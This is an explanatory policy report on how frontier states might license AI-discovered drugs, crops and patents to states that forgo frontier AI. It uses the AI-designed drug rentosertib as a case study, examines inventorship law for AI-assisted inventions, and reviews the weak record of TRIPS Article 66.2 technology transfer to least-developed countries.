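# Licensing AI-generated medicines, crops and patents to states that forgo frontier AI

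## The proposed exchange and the rights it would transfer

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems of the day. A handful of companies build them, mostly in the United States and China. These systems may create dangers that cross borders, including help with biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI, so several writers have proposed international agreements under which some states would not develop frontier AI. Forgoing states are those that accept this, and frontier states are those whose companies or agencies continue development. Because a forgoing state gives up a possible source of wealth and power, the proposals usually include benefit-sharing, which means efforts to extend AI's benefits to countries that might not otherwise receive them.

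One benefit a frontier state could offer is the right to use what AI helps scientists discover. The forgoing state would get licences to new medicines, crop varieties and other patented technologies, but not the AI systems that helped produce them. Governments, companies and charities have spent decades trying to move protected inventions to countries that did not make them, but the AI proposals have so far made little use of that experience.

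### Proposals for a bargain

Many of these proposals borrow from nuclear diplomacy. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech paired the peaceful use of atomic energy with limits on its dangers, and O'Keefe (2024) adapted the idea to AI in *Chips for Peace*. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and together prevent non-members from undercutting them, partly by controlling exports of advanced chips. Benefit-sharing compensates members for the other two commitments. O'Keefe suggests that recipients might choose among subsidized use of frontier models, help tailoring models to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, development of domestic expertise, and cash, but does not include rights to inventions among these options.

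Licences for medicines, crops and patents would, however, address one of O'Keefe's worries. Under a badly designed scheme, a state could leave the agreement, keep what it had received, such as chips or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and then build the systems it had promised not to build. A state that left with the formula for a medicine could still make the medicine, but the formula would not help it build those systems.

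Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a more coercive exchange in 2024. In a passage quoted in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve military superiority ("the stick") and offer AI's benefits ("the carrot") to a widening group of countries that supported its strategy. Amodei returned to the coalition in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with an example from medicine: members could harmonize their approval procedures so that AI-enabled drugs reach patients sooner. That would help with one obstacle, but it leaves open who owns the drugs and who may make them. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objected that the developing world appears in the essay only once, as a recipient of benefits that the coalition might choose to hand out. Other lists of what a frontier state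 could offer have included new cures and diagnostic tools, but they also do not specify the legal terms on which the recipient would hold them.

Other proposals offer access to hardware as an incentive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a Secure Chips Agreement under which only states with a certified system for regulating frontier AI could import the most advanced chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting the advance towards superintelligence everywhere, including in the United States and China, and mentions security and access to AI infrastructure as incentives to join. A universal halt would also reduce the supply of discoveries, so the licensing exchange makes most sense if someone continues to build frontier AI.

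The fullest survey of the options is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It lists three kinds of sharing: the resources for developing AI (computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods), access to finished AI systems, and the money that AI earns. It notes that frontier states could make any of these conditional on joining an agreement. A licence to a finished medicine fits none of the three. The closest match is a short discussion of public goods, which suggests prizes, advance purchase commitments and a global fund, but for developing AI applications for health or farming. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) instead combines redistribution of economic gains and technology transfer with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.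 Licences could fall under technology transfer.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), a research note, comes closer to the proposed exchange. It sketches a treaty for a single US-led project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Countries outside the project that stop training frontier models would be "in good standing". They would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models, promises that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of a 10 per cent equity stake, half of it divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population. They could also trade for new products that AI develops, while countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

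The draft treaty's terms fall short of a licence. The project would own the intellectual property in its own work, and transferring those rights to a private company would require a two-thirds vote. A country in good standing could buy the new drug, but the draft neither allows it to make the drug nor sets a price.

The case for offering licences instead of money is that they can cost the giver much less than they are worth to the recipient. Any number of factories can use the same formula at once, so a patent holder that licenses a country loses only the profit it would otherwise have made there. Where it expected to sell almost nothing, the licence costs it very little and may be worth a great deal to patients. Money is simpler, however, and Dennis and colleagues observe that recipients may value it above goods of equal worth because they can spend it as they like.

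Some governments are moving away from sharing discoveries. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that states may come to treat scientific discoveries as strategic assets, and cites Canadian programmes that subsidize computing power partly to keep the intellectual property from AI-driven research in the country. The bargain also faces a moral objection. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it, though they offer no detailed plan for delivering those benefits. If they are right, a frontier state could hardly justify withholding a life-saving drug from patients because their government had declined to sign the agreement.

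### Patents and licences

For a limited time, a patent lets its holder stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention without permission. In return, the holder must publish a description good enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1995 agreement on intellectual property, sets the minimum term at twenty years from filing. Trials and approval use up much of a medicine's term, often leaving little more than a decade of protected sales. Once the patent expires, any competent firm can make the drug, so a patent licence mostly benefits a country during the years between the drug's launch and the patent's expiry.

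Inventors can also keep their inventions secret. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe how the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them from rivals for more than three generations. Forceps entered general use only after Jan Palfijn published an independent design in 1723. Volvo, by contrast, patented Nils Bohlin's three-point seat belt of 1959 and let every other carmaker use it for free. Other carmakers needed only Volvo's permission because any engineer could see how the belt worked, whereas permission to make the forceps would have been useless until somebody disclosed the design.

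No patent is valid worldwide. Inventors apply to national offices, or to regional ones that act for several countries, and a United States patent has no force in Brazil. Treaties make it easier to file in many countries at once, but companies often skip markets that seem too small or poor to repay the fees. Where a company holds no patent, a local firm may make the invention without permission. The firm still needs permission to export to a country where a patent is in force, or to buy ingredients made in one. A promise of "rights to all our AI-discovered drugs" could therefore be worth a great deal to a forgoing state where the drugs are patented, but give a neighbouring state without those patents no legal right it lacked before.

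A licence is the holder's permission, and its terms decide how much the permission is worth:

- The **licensed territory** is the list of countries where the licensee may sell. The licence may name separate countries for manufacture.
- The field of use limits the purpose, for instance to one disease or to sales to public hospitals.
- The royalty is the payment to the holder, usually a percentage of sales.
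- The duration may run until the last patent expires or end sooner, and the licence will state what allows the holder to cancel it.

If the original company charges $3,000 for a year's treatment and a licensed firm can supply it for $150, a 5 per cent royalty on the licensed firm's sales comes to $7.50 a patient, so nearly all the saving reaches the buyer. If the same licence covers only public hospitals in a country where most people buy their own medicines, most of the saving is lost. The licence's terms on improvements also matter. Dennis and colleagues point to technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, where restrictive intellectual property clauses made it hard for recipients to adapt green technologies to local conditions.

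Most licences are voluntary, meaning the holder agrees to them. A government can also issue a compulsory licence, which authorizes use of the invention without the holder's consent, normally for payment. States that forgo frontier AI already have this power over patents in their own territory, so a frontier state's offer is useful only if it gives them more than compulsory licensing would.

Companies and universities usually own the patents, not the frontier state. A government that promised licences by treaty would therefore have to buy the rights, secure them in advance as a condition of research funding, or change its law. Forethought's single project would avoid this problem because it would own the patents itself.

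### One drug under four kinds of control

Suppose a company in a frontier state uses AI to design a molecule that slows chronic kidney disease, and a manufacturer in a forgoing state wants to produce it as a tablet for patients there.

The company first applies for a patent on the molecule at home, assuming that the law recognizes a human inventor behind a design that AI produced. It then has a year to file in other countries and keep the original filing date. Over time it also applies for patents on the crystal form of the active ingredient, the make-up of the tablet and the drug's use in particular patients, and these expire later. If the forgoing state has granted all of these patents, the manufacturer may need permission under each one, and could be sued if it has a licence only to the molecule.

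A manufacturer that has licensed the patents also needs know-how, the unpatented knowledge that reliable production depends on. A good chemist can make a few grams from the published description, but it will probably omit how to make a tonne at the same purity, which solvent supplier to avoid, and why one batch in ten fails. Companies often hold this knowledge as a trade secret. For a simple tablet, an experienced generic firm can usually work it out in a year or two. Vaccines and other products of living cells are far harder because small changes in the process can change the product, so the original maker's engineers may need to teach the manufacturer in person.

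The manufacturer must then show that the tablet is safe and that it works. The original company has already done this in trials on thousands of patients, which the manufacturer could not afford to repeat. Normally, the manufacturer can instead give its version and the original to a few dozen healthy volunteers and compare the levels of the drug in their blood. If the levels match within set limits, the regulator relies on the original company's trials for the remaining evidence. In many countries, though, the law bars regulators from relying on those trials for a period of years after the first approval. This rule, called data exclusivity, can block a generic even where no patent exists. A patent licence that does not cover trial data may therefore be of no use until that period ends.

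The last requirement is approval from the forgoing state's drug agency, which approves a particular product from a particular factory and will want to see the factory's records and perhaps inspect it. If the original company never registered the drug in that country, the agency may have no file to compare the copy against. Although a frontier state could arrange for the patents, know-how and trial data, it cannot grant another country's approval. It could help by paying for inspectors, sharing its own assessments, or working towards the common procedures that Amodei proposes.

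Crops involve similar rights and requirements under different names. A company may hold a patent on a drought-tolerance gene and a separate breeder's right in the variety that carries it. The parent lines needed to produce hybrid seed are the equivalent of know-how, and a biosafety agency must approve any genetically modified plant before farmers can sow it.

### Rich, middle-income and least-developed states

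Forgoing states would differ a good deal in which of these controls stands in their way, and in what they could demand for signing.

Rich states have capable regulators, their own drug companies and health systems that can pay, so their patients would get the kidney tablet early even without a licence, at full price. A licence would save such a state money and perhaps bring production home, but it would cost the patent holder a lot, because drug companies earn most of their profit in rich countries. These states also have the most bargaining power. Forethought makes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany founding members of its project because the chip supply chain depends on them, and founders get votes and large shareholdings, far more than countries that merely stay in good standing. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* adds that mid-sized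 economies could pool their resources and build advanced AI themselves. A country with that alternative is unlikely to give it up for cheaper medicines alone.

Middle-income states range from just above $1,145 to $14,005 in national income per head, by the World Bank's figures for 2023, which Dennis and colleagues use. Most of these countries must grant drug patents under TRIPS, and several, especially India, have manufacturers that could produce a new medicine quickly once the law allowed it. A licence therefore removes a real obstacle for them. Their bargaining power comes mainly from their markets. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) singles out India, then OpenAI's second-largest market, as a country that might demand benefits on its own terms.

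The United Nations lists some forty least-developed countries, the poorest and most vulnerable economies, though the World Bank classes a number of them as middle-income. Those in the World Trade Organization need not grant or enforce patents on medicines until 2033, so a patent licence alone, for use at home, may add little to what they can already do. They are more likely to lack a factory, an adequately staffed regulator, or the money to buy the tablet even at $150 a year, so know-how, supplies and finance would matter more to them than legal permission.

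They also have the least to bargain with. None is close to building frontier AI, so a frontier state gains little from their promise not to build it. Wiaterek and Snoeij describe a precedent in global health, where poorer countries have provided genetic resources for research but have usually failed to get the resulting products, such as those for pandemics, in exchange. Still, their signatures would have some value to a frontier state that wanted the agreement to hold, because a developer could try to escape the rules by building its data centre in a country that had not signed.

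## Rentosertib: what there is to license in a drug designed with AI

Rentosertib is a real drug that comes close to the hypothetical kidney tablet. It is an oral treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that mostly affects people over 60 and kills half of patients within about two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company listed in Hong Kong, used AI both to choose the protein that rentosertib blocks and to design the molecule.

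### From project start to Phase III

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company found the drug. Its software combined data from patients' tissue with scientific papers, grant applications and trial records to rank proteins that a drug might act on. The scientists limited the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that small molecules can often block, and filtered for novelty. TNIK, a kinase that researchers had not studied as a target for this disease, ranked first on a list of five.

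A second program then generated molecules to block TNIK. The scientists chose the pocket in the enzyme where the molecule should sit, required a chemical bond at a particular point, and favoured structures that would fill a cavity behind it. They made and tested the most promising candidates. The early ones bound tightly to TNIK but dissolved poorly, and liver enzymes broke them down too fast. Further rounds of optimization produced rentosertib.

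Work began in October 2019, according to Insilico Medicine's *Application Proof*, a 2025 draft of its stock-market prospectus. The company announced the molecule as its preclinical candidate in February 2021 (Insilico Medicine, 2021). *From Start to Phase 1 in 30 Months* (Insilico Medicine, 2022) reports that the first Phase I trial started a year later. A Phase IIa trial ran in China from June 2023 to August 2024. The company announced the Phase III trial in July 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026) and reported the first dose in September (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

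Nearly seven years passed between the start of the project and the first Phase III patient. AI mainly shortened the first stage, which took 16 months instead of the two and a half to four years that the company says is usual. The draft prospectus gives 18 months as the time from finding the target to the first human trial, but the company's own dates put Phase I 28 months after the start of the project.

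*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a small Phase IIa trial in which 71 patients were randomly assigned to one of three doses or a placebo for twelve weeks, with 17 or 18 people in each group. The primary measure was safety, defined as the share of patients who had at least one adverse event during treatment. It was 72 per cent on 30 mg once a day, 83 per cent on each of the two higher doses, and 71 per cent on placebo. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

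A secondary measure, forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath), attracted more attention. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients taking 60 mg once a day (95 per cent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 ml in those on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). The difference is about 119 ml, but a rough calculation from these intervals gives a range from slightly below zero to nearly 250 ml, so chance could explain it. Zuojun Xu, who led the trial, cautioned in a statement from Insilico Medicine (2025) that the groups were small and larger studies would have to confirm the result.

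Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported that Insilico skipped the intermediate Phase IIb trial and went straight to Phase III in China. The trial will give 320 patients either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. It will run at 47 centres and compare how fast forced vital capacity declines in the two groups, according to the trade magazine Respiratory Therapy. Results are unlikely before 2028.

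Few other AI-discovered drugs have reached human trials. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that these drugs tend to do better than conventional drugs in Phase I, but that the advantage may not last in later trials, which test whether a drug works. Verge Genomics's candidate for the nerve disease ALS failed to progress beyond an early trial.

### Which drugs count as AI-discovered

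Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to market. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun a priority review and should decide by mid-March 2027. In a head-to-head trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35 per cent of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14 per cent for Sotyktu, an existing drug that blocks the same enzyme.

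It is disputed whether zasocitinib was designed by AI, though the trade press often says it was, as in pharmaphorum's *Insilico ends 2025 with $293m Hong Kong IPO*. The enzyme it acts on was already a well-known drug target. Two American companies, Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger, designed the molecule largely with software that uses physics to calculate how tightly a candidate will bind, and machine learning played a smaller part. Drug companies have used this kind of computer-aided design for decades.

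The label would matter under a treaty that promised licences to "AI-discovered" medicines. Takeda could argue that zasocitinib wasn't covered, and a state that had forgone frontier AI would have trouble proving otherwise, because the company owns the records of how chemists arrived at the molecule. Patent law would make this harder, because a company has to show that people invented a drug in order to patent it, so its lawyers would already have evidence that AI was only a tool. A promise that covered every new medicine approved after a certain date, or a named list of drugs, would avoid the argument.

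### What a rentosertib licence would contain

A manufacturer that wanted to make rentosertib would start with the patents. Ren and colleagues cite an international application for the molecule, WO2022179528A1, which Insilico has to turn into a patent in each country or region where it wants protection. Patents based on this application would expire in the early 2040s, so if the drug were approved around 2030, a licence would be useful for little more than a decade. Insilico may also hold later patents on particular forms or uses. Insilico Medicine's *Annual Report 2025* records a January 2026 trial application for an inhaled version, which a licence limited to the oral drug would not cover.

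The licensee would also need the right to rely on the trial data. The evidence so far comes mostly from China, including the only completed trial in patients, so a regulator elsewhere might want more. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a second Phase IIa trial, planned for 60 patients in the United States, and a good licence would include those results and any later reports of liver damage. The manufacturing know-how would cover the route for making the molecule, the limits on impurities and the tests for each batch. As with the kidney tablet, an experienced generic firm could probably work out most of this itself.

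The manufacturer would not need Insilico's AI. Insilico sells software subscriptions and licenses its drugs separately, so a frontier state could arrange to transfer a drug without the software. Insilico says in the draft prospectus that it holds global rights to its drugs, so for now it would be the only company to negotiate with. But it has already licensed three other drugs to international companies for upfront fees, milestone payments and royalties, in deals potentially worth $2 billion or more. If it sold exclusive rights to rentosertib in some region, any later promise of the drug to a forgoing state there would also require the buyer's agreement.

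### Who can be the inventor

Any licence to the patents depends on their validity, and a valid US patent needs a human inventor. American courts define invention as conception, which means forming in one's mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. For a new chemical, that idea must include its structure and a way to make it. An inventor need not do the laboratory work. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, held that a company's scientists had conceived of using the drug AZT against HIV before government scientists ran the tests that showed it might work.

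The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has changed how it applies this rule to AI-assisted inventions. In February 2024 it issued guidance that applied the test for joint inventors to people who had used AI. Under that test, each person must contribute significantly to the conception. USPTO's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) withdrew the earlier guidance entirely in November 2025. The office now treats AI systems as tools and applies the ordinary conception test whether or not the inventor used them. It also presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors.

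Because of that presumption, examiners will rarely investigate how a company found its molecule. But a generic manufacturer can later challenge the patent in court, demand the prompts and computer logs, and argue that none of the named inventors conceived the drug. The owner can correct a patent that names the wrong people only if there is a human inventor to name instead.

Rentosertib's patent looks fairly safe from challenge because Insilico's scientists chose the binding site, set the chemical constraints, selected which compounds to make and worked through the problems that tests revealed. A challenger could still point out that the software generated the structures, and that choosing where a molecule should bind is different from conceiving the molecule.

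Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has tested the rule. From 2018 he filed patent applications around the world for a food container and a flashing emergency light, and named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. The Federal Circuit rejected his case in 2022, and the UK Supreme Court rejected it in 2023. The British judges noted that the outcome might have been different if Thaler had named himself as the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool. Japan's Intellectual Property High Court also ruled against him in January 2025, and left any change in the law to the legislature.

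Courts in Germany and Switzerland avoided the problem by accepting a human as the inventor. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2024 that Thaler could name himself as inventor and add that DABUS had generated the invention. In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court refused to register DABUS but accepted Thaler, because he had recognized the output as an invention and applied to protect it.

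South Africa granted Thaler a patent in 2021 with DABUS listed as the inventor. Its patent office checked the paperwork but not the merits, so the grant does little to settle the law, and a court could still revoke it. The grant still matters for a licensing promise, because a company could have no patent on a drug in the United States but a registered one in South Africa. A local manufacturer there would have to take a licence or pay for a lawsuit to have the patent revoked.

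### A molecule from a one-line request

Suppose a manager at a drug company asks an AI agent to find a drug for lung fibrosis. The agent selects a target, designs several hundred molecules, orders samples of the best from a contract laboratory, and uses the test results to improve the design. Two months later it returns one structure, instructions for making it and a file of test data. The manager reads the file and forwards it to the patent department.

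The manager probably did not conceive this molecule. When making the request, the manager had a goal but no idea of the structure. US courts have long held that suggesting a result without the means of achieving it does not make someone an inventor. By the time the manager learned the structure, the invention was complete. No programmer at the AI company had the molecule in mind either.

The manager could still argue that they are the inventor. American law sometimes accepts that a chemist conceives a compound only on making it and recognizing what it is, even if the chemist came upon it by accident. If the agent is merely a tool, as the USPTO now maintains, the manager might be like a chemist who finds an unexpected crystal in a flask. But the agent has already identified the compound and explained its use, which leaves the manager little to recognize. No US court has decided such a case,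 and the Federal Circuit expressly left open the question of inventions that people make with AI's help. Under the Swiss approach, the manager would have a good chance.

Companies can reduce the risk by giving chemists a real part in the work, such as altering the structure or choosing among competing designs, and by recording what they did. Patents on a new formulation or dose that people conceived may also remain valid. As AI agents improve, however, the human contribution may add cost without improving the drug.

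### When no valid patent exists

Without a valid patent on the invention, the frontier state would have no patent licence to offer. Any capable firm could lawfully make the molecule in any country. Patients might be better off, but the drug would no longer be a reason to sign the treaty, since a country that refused would have the same right to make it.

That assumes the drug reaches the market. Phase III trials cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company may not pay for them if rivals can copy the product immediately. The legal scholar Benjamin Roin argued in *Unpatentable Drugs and the Standards of Patentability* (2009) that companies regularly drop promising molecules for this reason. Exclusive rights granted by drug regulators would reduce this risk. Rentosertib has orphan drug status from the FDA, a designation for treatments of rare diseases. Once approved for lung fibrosis,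 it would have seven years of US exclusivity for that use, even if its patents were invalidated.

Other companies might turn to secrecy. A small molecule is hard to hide, because regulators publish its structure and any competent chemist can analyse a tablet, but a company can hide the production process for a vaccine, the parent lines of a hybrid crop, or a catalyst that never leaves the factory. For a forgoing state, secrecy could be worse than a patent. A secret has no expiry date, and because it loses its value once it spreads, its owner has good reason not to teach it fully even to a licensee.

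AI could also undermine patents by making more inventions obvious. A patent office must refuse to patent an invention that would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Ryan Abbott, the law professor who led Thaler's test cases, argued in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) that once researchers routinely use inventive machines, patent offices should instead ask what would be obvious to such a machine. As the machines improved, fewer inventions would qualify for patents, until almost none did. The USPTO asked for public comments on the issue in 2024.

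This argument is somewhat weaker for new chemical compounds. US courts usually ask whether a chemist would have chosen a particular known compound as a starting point and had reason to change it as the inventor did, with a reasonable expectation of success. There are so many possible drug-like molecules that two AI systems given the same instructions may well return different ones. But if several companies' agents repeatedly produced the same structure, a challenger would have strong evidence that it was obvious. TRIPS requires patents for inventions that involve an "inventive step" but doesn't define the phrase, so a forgoing state could adopt Abbott's standard and refuse many of the patents it would otherwise need licences for.

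### The AI developer's share

The company that supplied the AI may also have a claim, although the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic have assigned to the customer any rights the developer holds in the output. Such terms settle ownership between the developer and the customer, but they cannot create a patent where the law recognizes no inventor.

Developers may want more as their systems become better at research. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that licensing and intellectual-property agreements would let the company share in the value created in fields such as drug discovery. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, already designs molecules for Eli Lilly and Novartis under 2024 agreements that provide for upfront fees, milestone payments and royalties.

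A royalty of this kind would complicate a licence to a forgoing state. If the drug company owed the developer a percentage of sales, allowing a generic firm to sell at cost would reduce the developer's income, and the contract might require the developer's consent. A frontier state is at least likely to regulate the developer closely, more so than a drug company that only uses the developer's models.

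### The state that signs and the company that owns

Rentosertib and zasocitinib show that the owners of AI-designed drugs are not always based in frontier states. Insilico's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands and has its main office in Hong Kong. Ren and colleagues list company researchers in Shanghai, Abu Dhabi, Hong Kong, New York and Montreal. Zasocitinib came from American companies, but the Japanese company Takeda bought it in 2023 for $4 billion upfront. A US promise to license American AI discoveries might not cover either drug, and Japan might itself be one of the states that forgo frontier AI.

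Even where the owner is American, signing a treaty would not transfer its patents. But under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, the US government can use any patented invention, or have a contractor make it, without asking the owner. The owner cannot stop this in court and can only sue the government for "reasonable and entire compensation". The Defense Department used this power in the late 1950s and 1960s to buy cheaper generic drugs from Europe.

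Section 1498 would let the US government hire an American factory to make a patented drug, and the government could then try to send the supply to a forgoing state. It would not let a factory in that state make the drug, because the US statute has no effect on patents granted abroad. The forgoing state would have to issue its own compulsory licence for local production or import. The section also does not oblige the patent owner to hand over know-how. If the government published confidential trial data that it had promised to protect, the data's owner could claim compensation under the Constitution, as the US Supreme Court held for pesticide data in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

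China's patent law has a provision aimed more directly at foreign patients. It allows the patent office to license a domestic firm to make a patented medicine for export to countries that qualify under the relevant treaties. That could cover rentosertib if Insilico holds a Chinese patent on it, although the buyer would still have to deal with any patent in its own country.

Congress could also compel American companies to license their foreign patents, but it would probably have to pay them, and the price would be highest once a drug had succeeded. A government can get the rights for less before the invention exists, for instance by making them a condition of research funding. It could also allow AI developers to sell frontier models only if they put a licensing duty into their customers' contracts. Neither condition would bind Insilico if it took no American research money and used only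 its own software.

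## The promise to transfer technology to least-developed countries

A frontier state that does not own its companies' inventions could promise only to encourage the companies to share them. Rich countries made a similar promise in Article 66.2 of TRIPS. It requires developed members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to "provide incentives to enterprises and institutions in their territories" to promote technology transfer to least-developed members, so that those countries can build "a sound and viable technological base". The duty is binding and has no end date, but its wording makes it very hard to prove that any country has broken it.

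### The bargain of 1994

TRIPS obliged countries that imported most of their technology to protect foreign companies' patents, which meant paying those companies more. *Protecting Public Health through Technology Transfer* (2022) cites a World Bank estimate that developing countries' compliance would move more than $20 billion in income to technology-creating nations, chiefly the United States, Germany and France. In return, poorer countries were supposed to gain technology, research and industry worth more than the extra payments. Many also hoped for better access to rich countries' markets for their textiles and farm goods, which the same trade talks covered.

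*Least-developed countries, transfer of technology and the TRIPS Agreement* (Watal and Caminero, 2018), a WTO staff paper, traces Article 66.2 to a request that Bangladesh made in 1989 on behalf of the least-developed countries. These countries wanted exemption from the new rules, technical help in preparing for them, and effective access to technology. They got most of this on paper. The exemption has proved the most reliable part, because the WTO has repeatedly extended it, and it now frees them from most of TRIPS until July 2034.

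Brazil wanted patent owners themselves to contribute to technology transfer by licensing on better terms, but its demand received less sympathy because large developing countries were the main target of the new patent rules. Watal and Caminero observe that a country with a big market, such as China, can extract technology in exchange for market access whatever the treaties require. The least-developed countries received a written promise but had the least power to enforce it.

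### What the wording leaves open

A government can comply with Article 66.2 without any technology reaching a poor country, because it only has to offer incentives, not ensure that they work. TRIPS does not define "incentive". A grant to a company that trains engineers in Malawi would surely count, but a general tax break for investment abroad might count too.

"Technology transfer" has no agreed meaning. New Zealand's definition includes equipment, skills, blueprints and links between producers. Japan also counts help with strengthening intellectual property protection, so it can report a seminar for patent officials as technology transfer. Suerie Moon, then a doctoral researcher at Harvard, found that only five of the 22 governments that had reported on their efforts by 2007 defined the term.

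The article sets no amount or deadline. In 2000 the United States told the TRIPS Council, the WTO body that oversees the agreement, that a country already in compliance had nothing more to do. On that reading, a government could satisfy the article with aid programmes it would have run anyway.

It is not even clear which countries owe the duty, because WTO members decide for themselves whether they are developed. The 1992 UN climate convention avoids this problem with an annex naming the countries that must promote and finance the transfer of environmental technology, though only "as appropriate".

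### The reporting duty

For almost three years after TRIPS took effect, nobody raised Article 66.2 in the Council. Bangladesh mentioned it in passing in September 1997, and in December 1998 Haiti asked how developed countries were carrying it out. The first reports arrived in 1999. The WTO's staff summarized them and found that most of the information did not separate least-developed countries from other developing ones.

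Edward Chisanga, Zambia's delegate, then pressed for details, including which technologies had been transferred, by what means, and how the recipients could influence the choice. Ministers meeting in Doha in 2001 ordered a monitoring system, and the Council adopted one in February 2003. Developed members must now submit a full report every three years and an update in the years between. Each report should describe the incentives, the agency that provides them and the companies or institutions that can use them. It should also give any available information on how the incentives work in practice, such as the technology transferred, the terms and the recipient countries.

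The words "any available" weakened the last requirement, and governments may also withhold confidential business information. During the negotiations, the European Communities (now the European Union) had said it could not supply licence terms because companies often kept them secret and no public register existed. The Council was due to review the system after three years, but Watal and Caminero found it had still not done so.

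### What governments reported

Moon (2008), in *Does TRIPS Art. 66.2 Encourage Technology Transfer to LDCs*, read all 830 pages of reports submitted from 1999 to 2007 and counted 292 separate programmes and policies. Only 90 (31 per cent) specifically targeted least-developed WTO members, and 64 of those (22 per cent of all 292) involved technology transfer. Including least-developed countries outside the WTO raises these figures to 116 and 84.

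Moon's test was lenient. Technical scholarships, insurance for investors, support for schools, and skilled volunteers all passed, but many programmes still failed. Spain reported a database of Spanish-language patents for Latin America, where Moon counted no least-developed countries. Australia listed about $300 million of aid for better governance without identifying any technology in it. Ireland reported that it was not involved in technology transfer, but argued that its aid for basic needs would help countries benefit from other governments' programmes.

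The 22 per cent is a share of what governments chose to report, which left out some relevant schemes, so it does not measure everything rich countries did. It also does not show whether the technology arrived or whether Article 66.2 caused anyone to send it. Moon found only one case, in Sweden, where a government attributed a particular programme to the article. In a second study, *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (2011), she again found little evidence of significant incentives beyond business as usual, and concluded that the reports did not work as a monitoring system.

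The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD (2010), judged that eight special measures for least-developed countries, including Article 66.2, had brought largely symbolic benefits. Fox (2019), in *Technology Transfer and the TRIPS Agreement*, concluded that developed countries were not meeting their obligation.

Later reports are better organized and describe many more programmes. The WTO (2023) counted over 754 in the reports for 2018 to 2020, but this total is not comparable with Moon's 292, because she tested each programme for its target and content. In *Reflection on the implementation of Decision on Implementation of Article 66.2*, a WTO staff review of the same period, van Weelde, Wu and colleagues (2023) sorted 708 programmes into seven fields, which included intellectual property, business and finance, and social sciences as well as agriculture and health. Watal and Caminero had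 earlier found support for Zambia's elections among the reported programmes.

Participation has since fallen. The WTO's *Annual Report on Notifications and Other Information Flows* (2026) lists 13 developed members that reported programmes in the 2025 cycle, the fewest since the system began in 2003, compared with an average of 16.6. Canada, Japan, the United States and the European Union have reported every year. Much of the variation comes from individual EU countries, which are counted when they add their own section to the EU's joint report.

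### Who owns the technology and who can use it

At the first annual review, in November 2003, Bangladesh's representative complained that the reports left out basic information. The European Union answered that private companies hold most technology, and that firms in least-developed countries often lacked the expertise to find a supplier or adapt what they bought to local conditions. The United States asked Bangladesh to identify what was wrong with the American report but never got an answer.

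Governments still rely on the argument that private companies own the technology, as the LDC Group's *Proposal on the Implementation of Article 66.2* (2018) records. JURIST's *Article 66.2 of TRIPS Agreement* (2021) gives this argument some support, since TRIPS treats patents as private rights. But Article 66.2 requires only incentives, and a government can pay a company to share technology the company owns. Australia's delegate told the Council in one of its early debates that giving money to enterprises was possibly one of the most effective ways to meet the article's aims. Governments can also license inventions from their own laboratories.

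The argument that poor countries lack the capacity to use new technology is harder to dismiss. At a panel covered in IP-Watch's *Panel Policy Answers Needed to Boost Technology Transfer to LDCs* (2008), a speaker named Foray explained that knowledge brought in by trade or foreign investment spreads only where local people and firms can absorb it. Countries that can absorb it attract more investment, which further improves their capacity, while low-income countries fall behind. Still, some least-developed countries can use advanced technology with a partner's help. Watal and Caminero mention an Indian company that produced newer HIV medicines in Uganda, which was possible because of the country's exemption from medicine patents.

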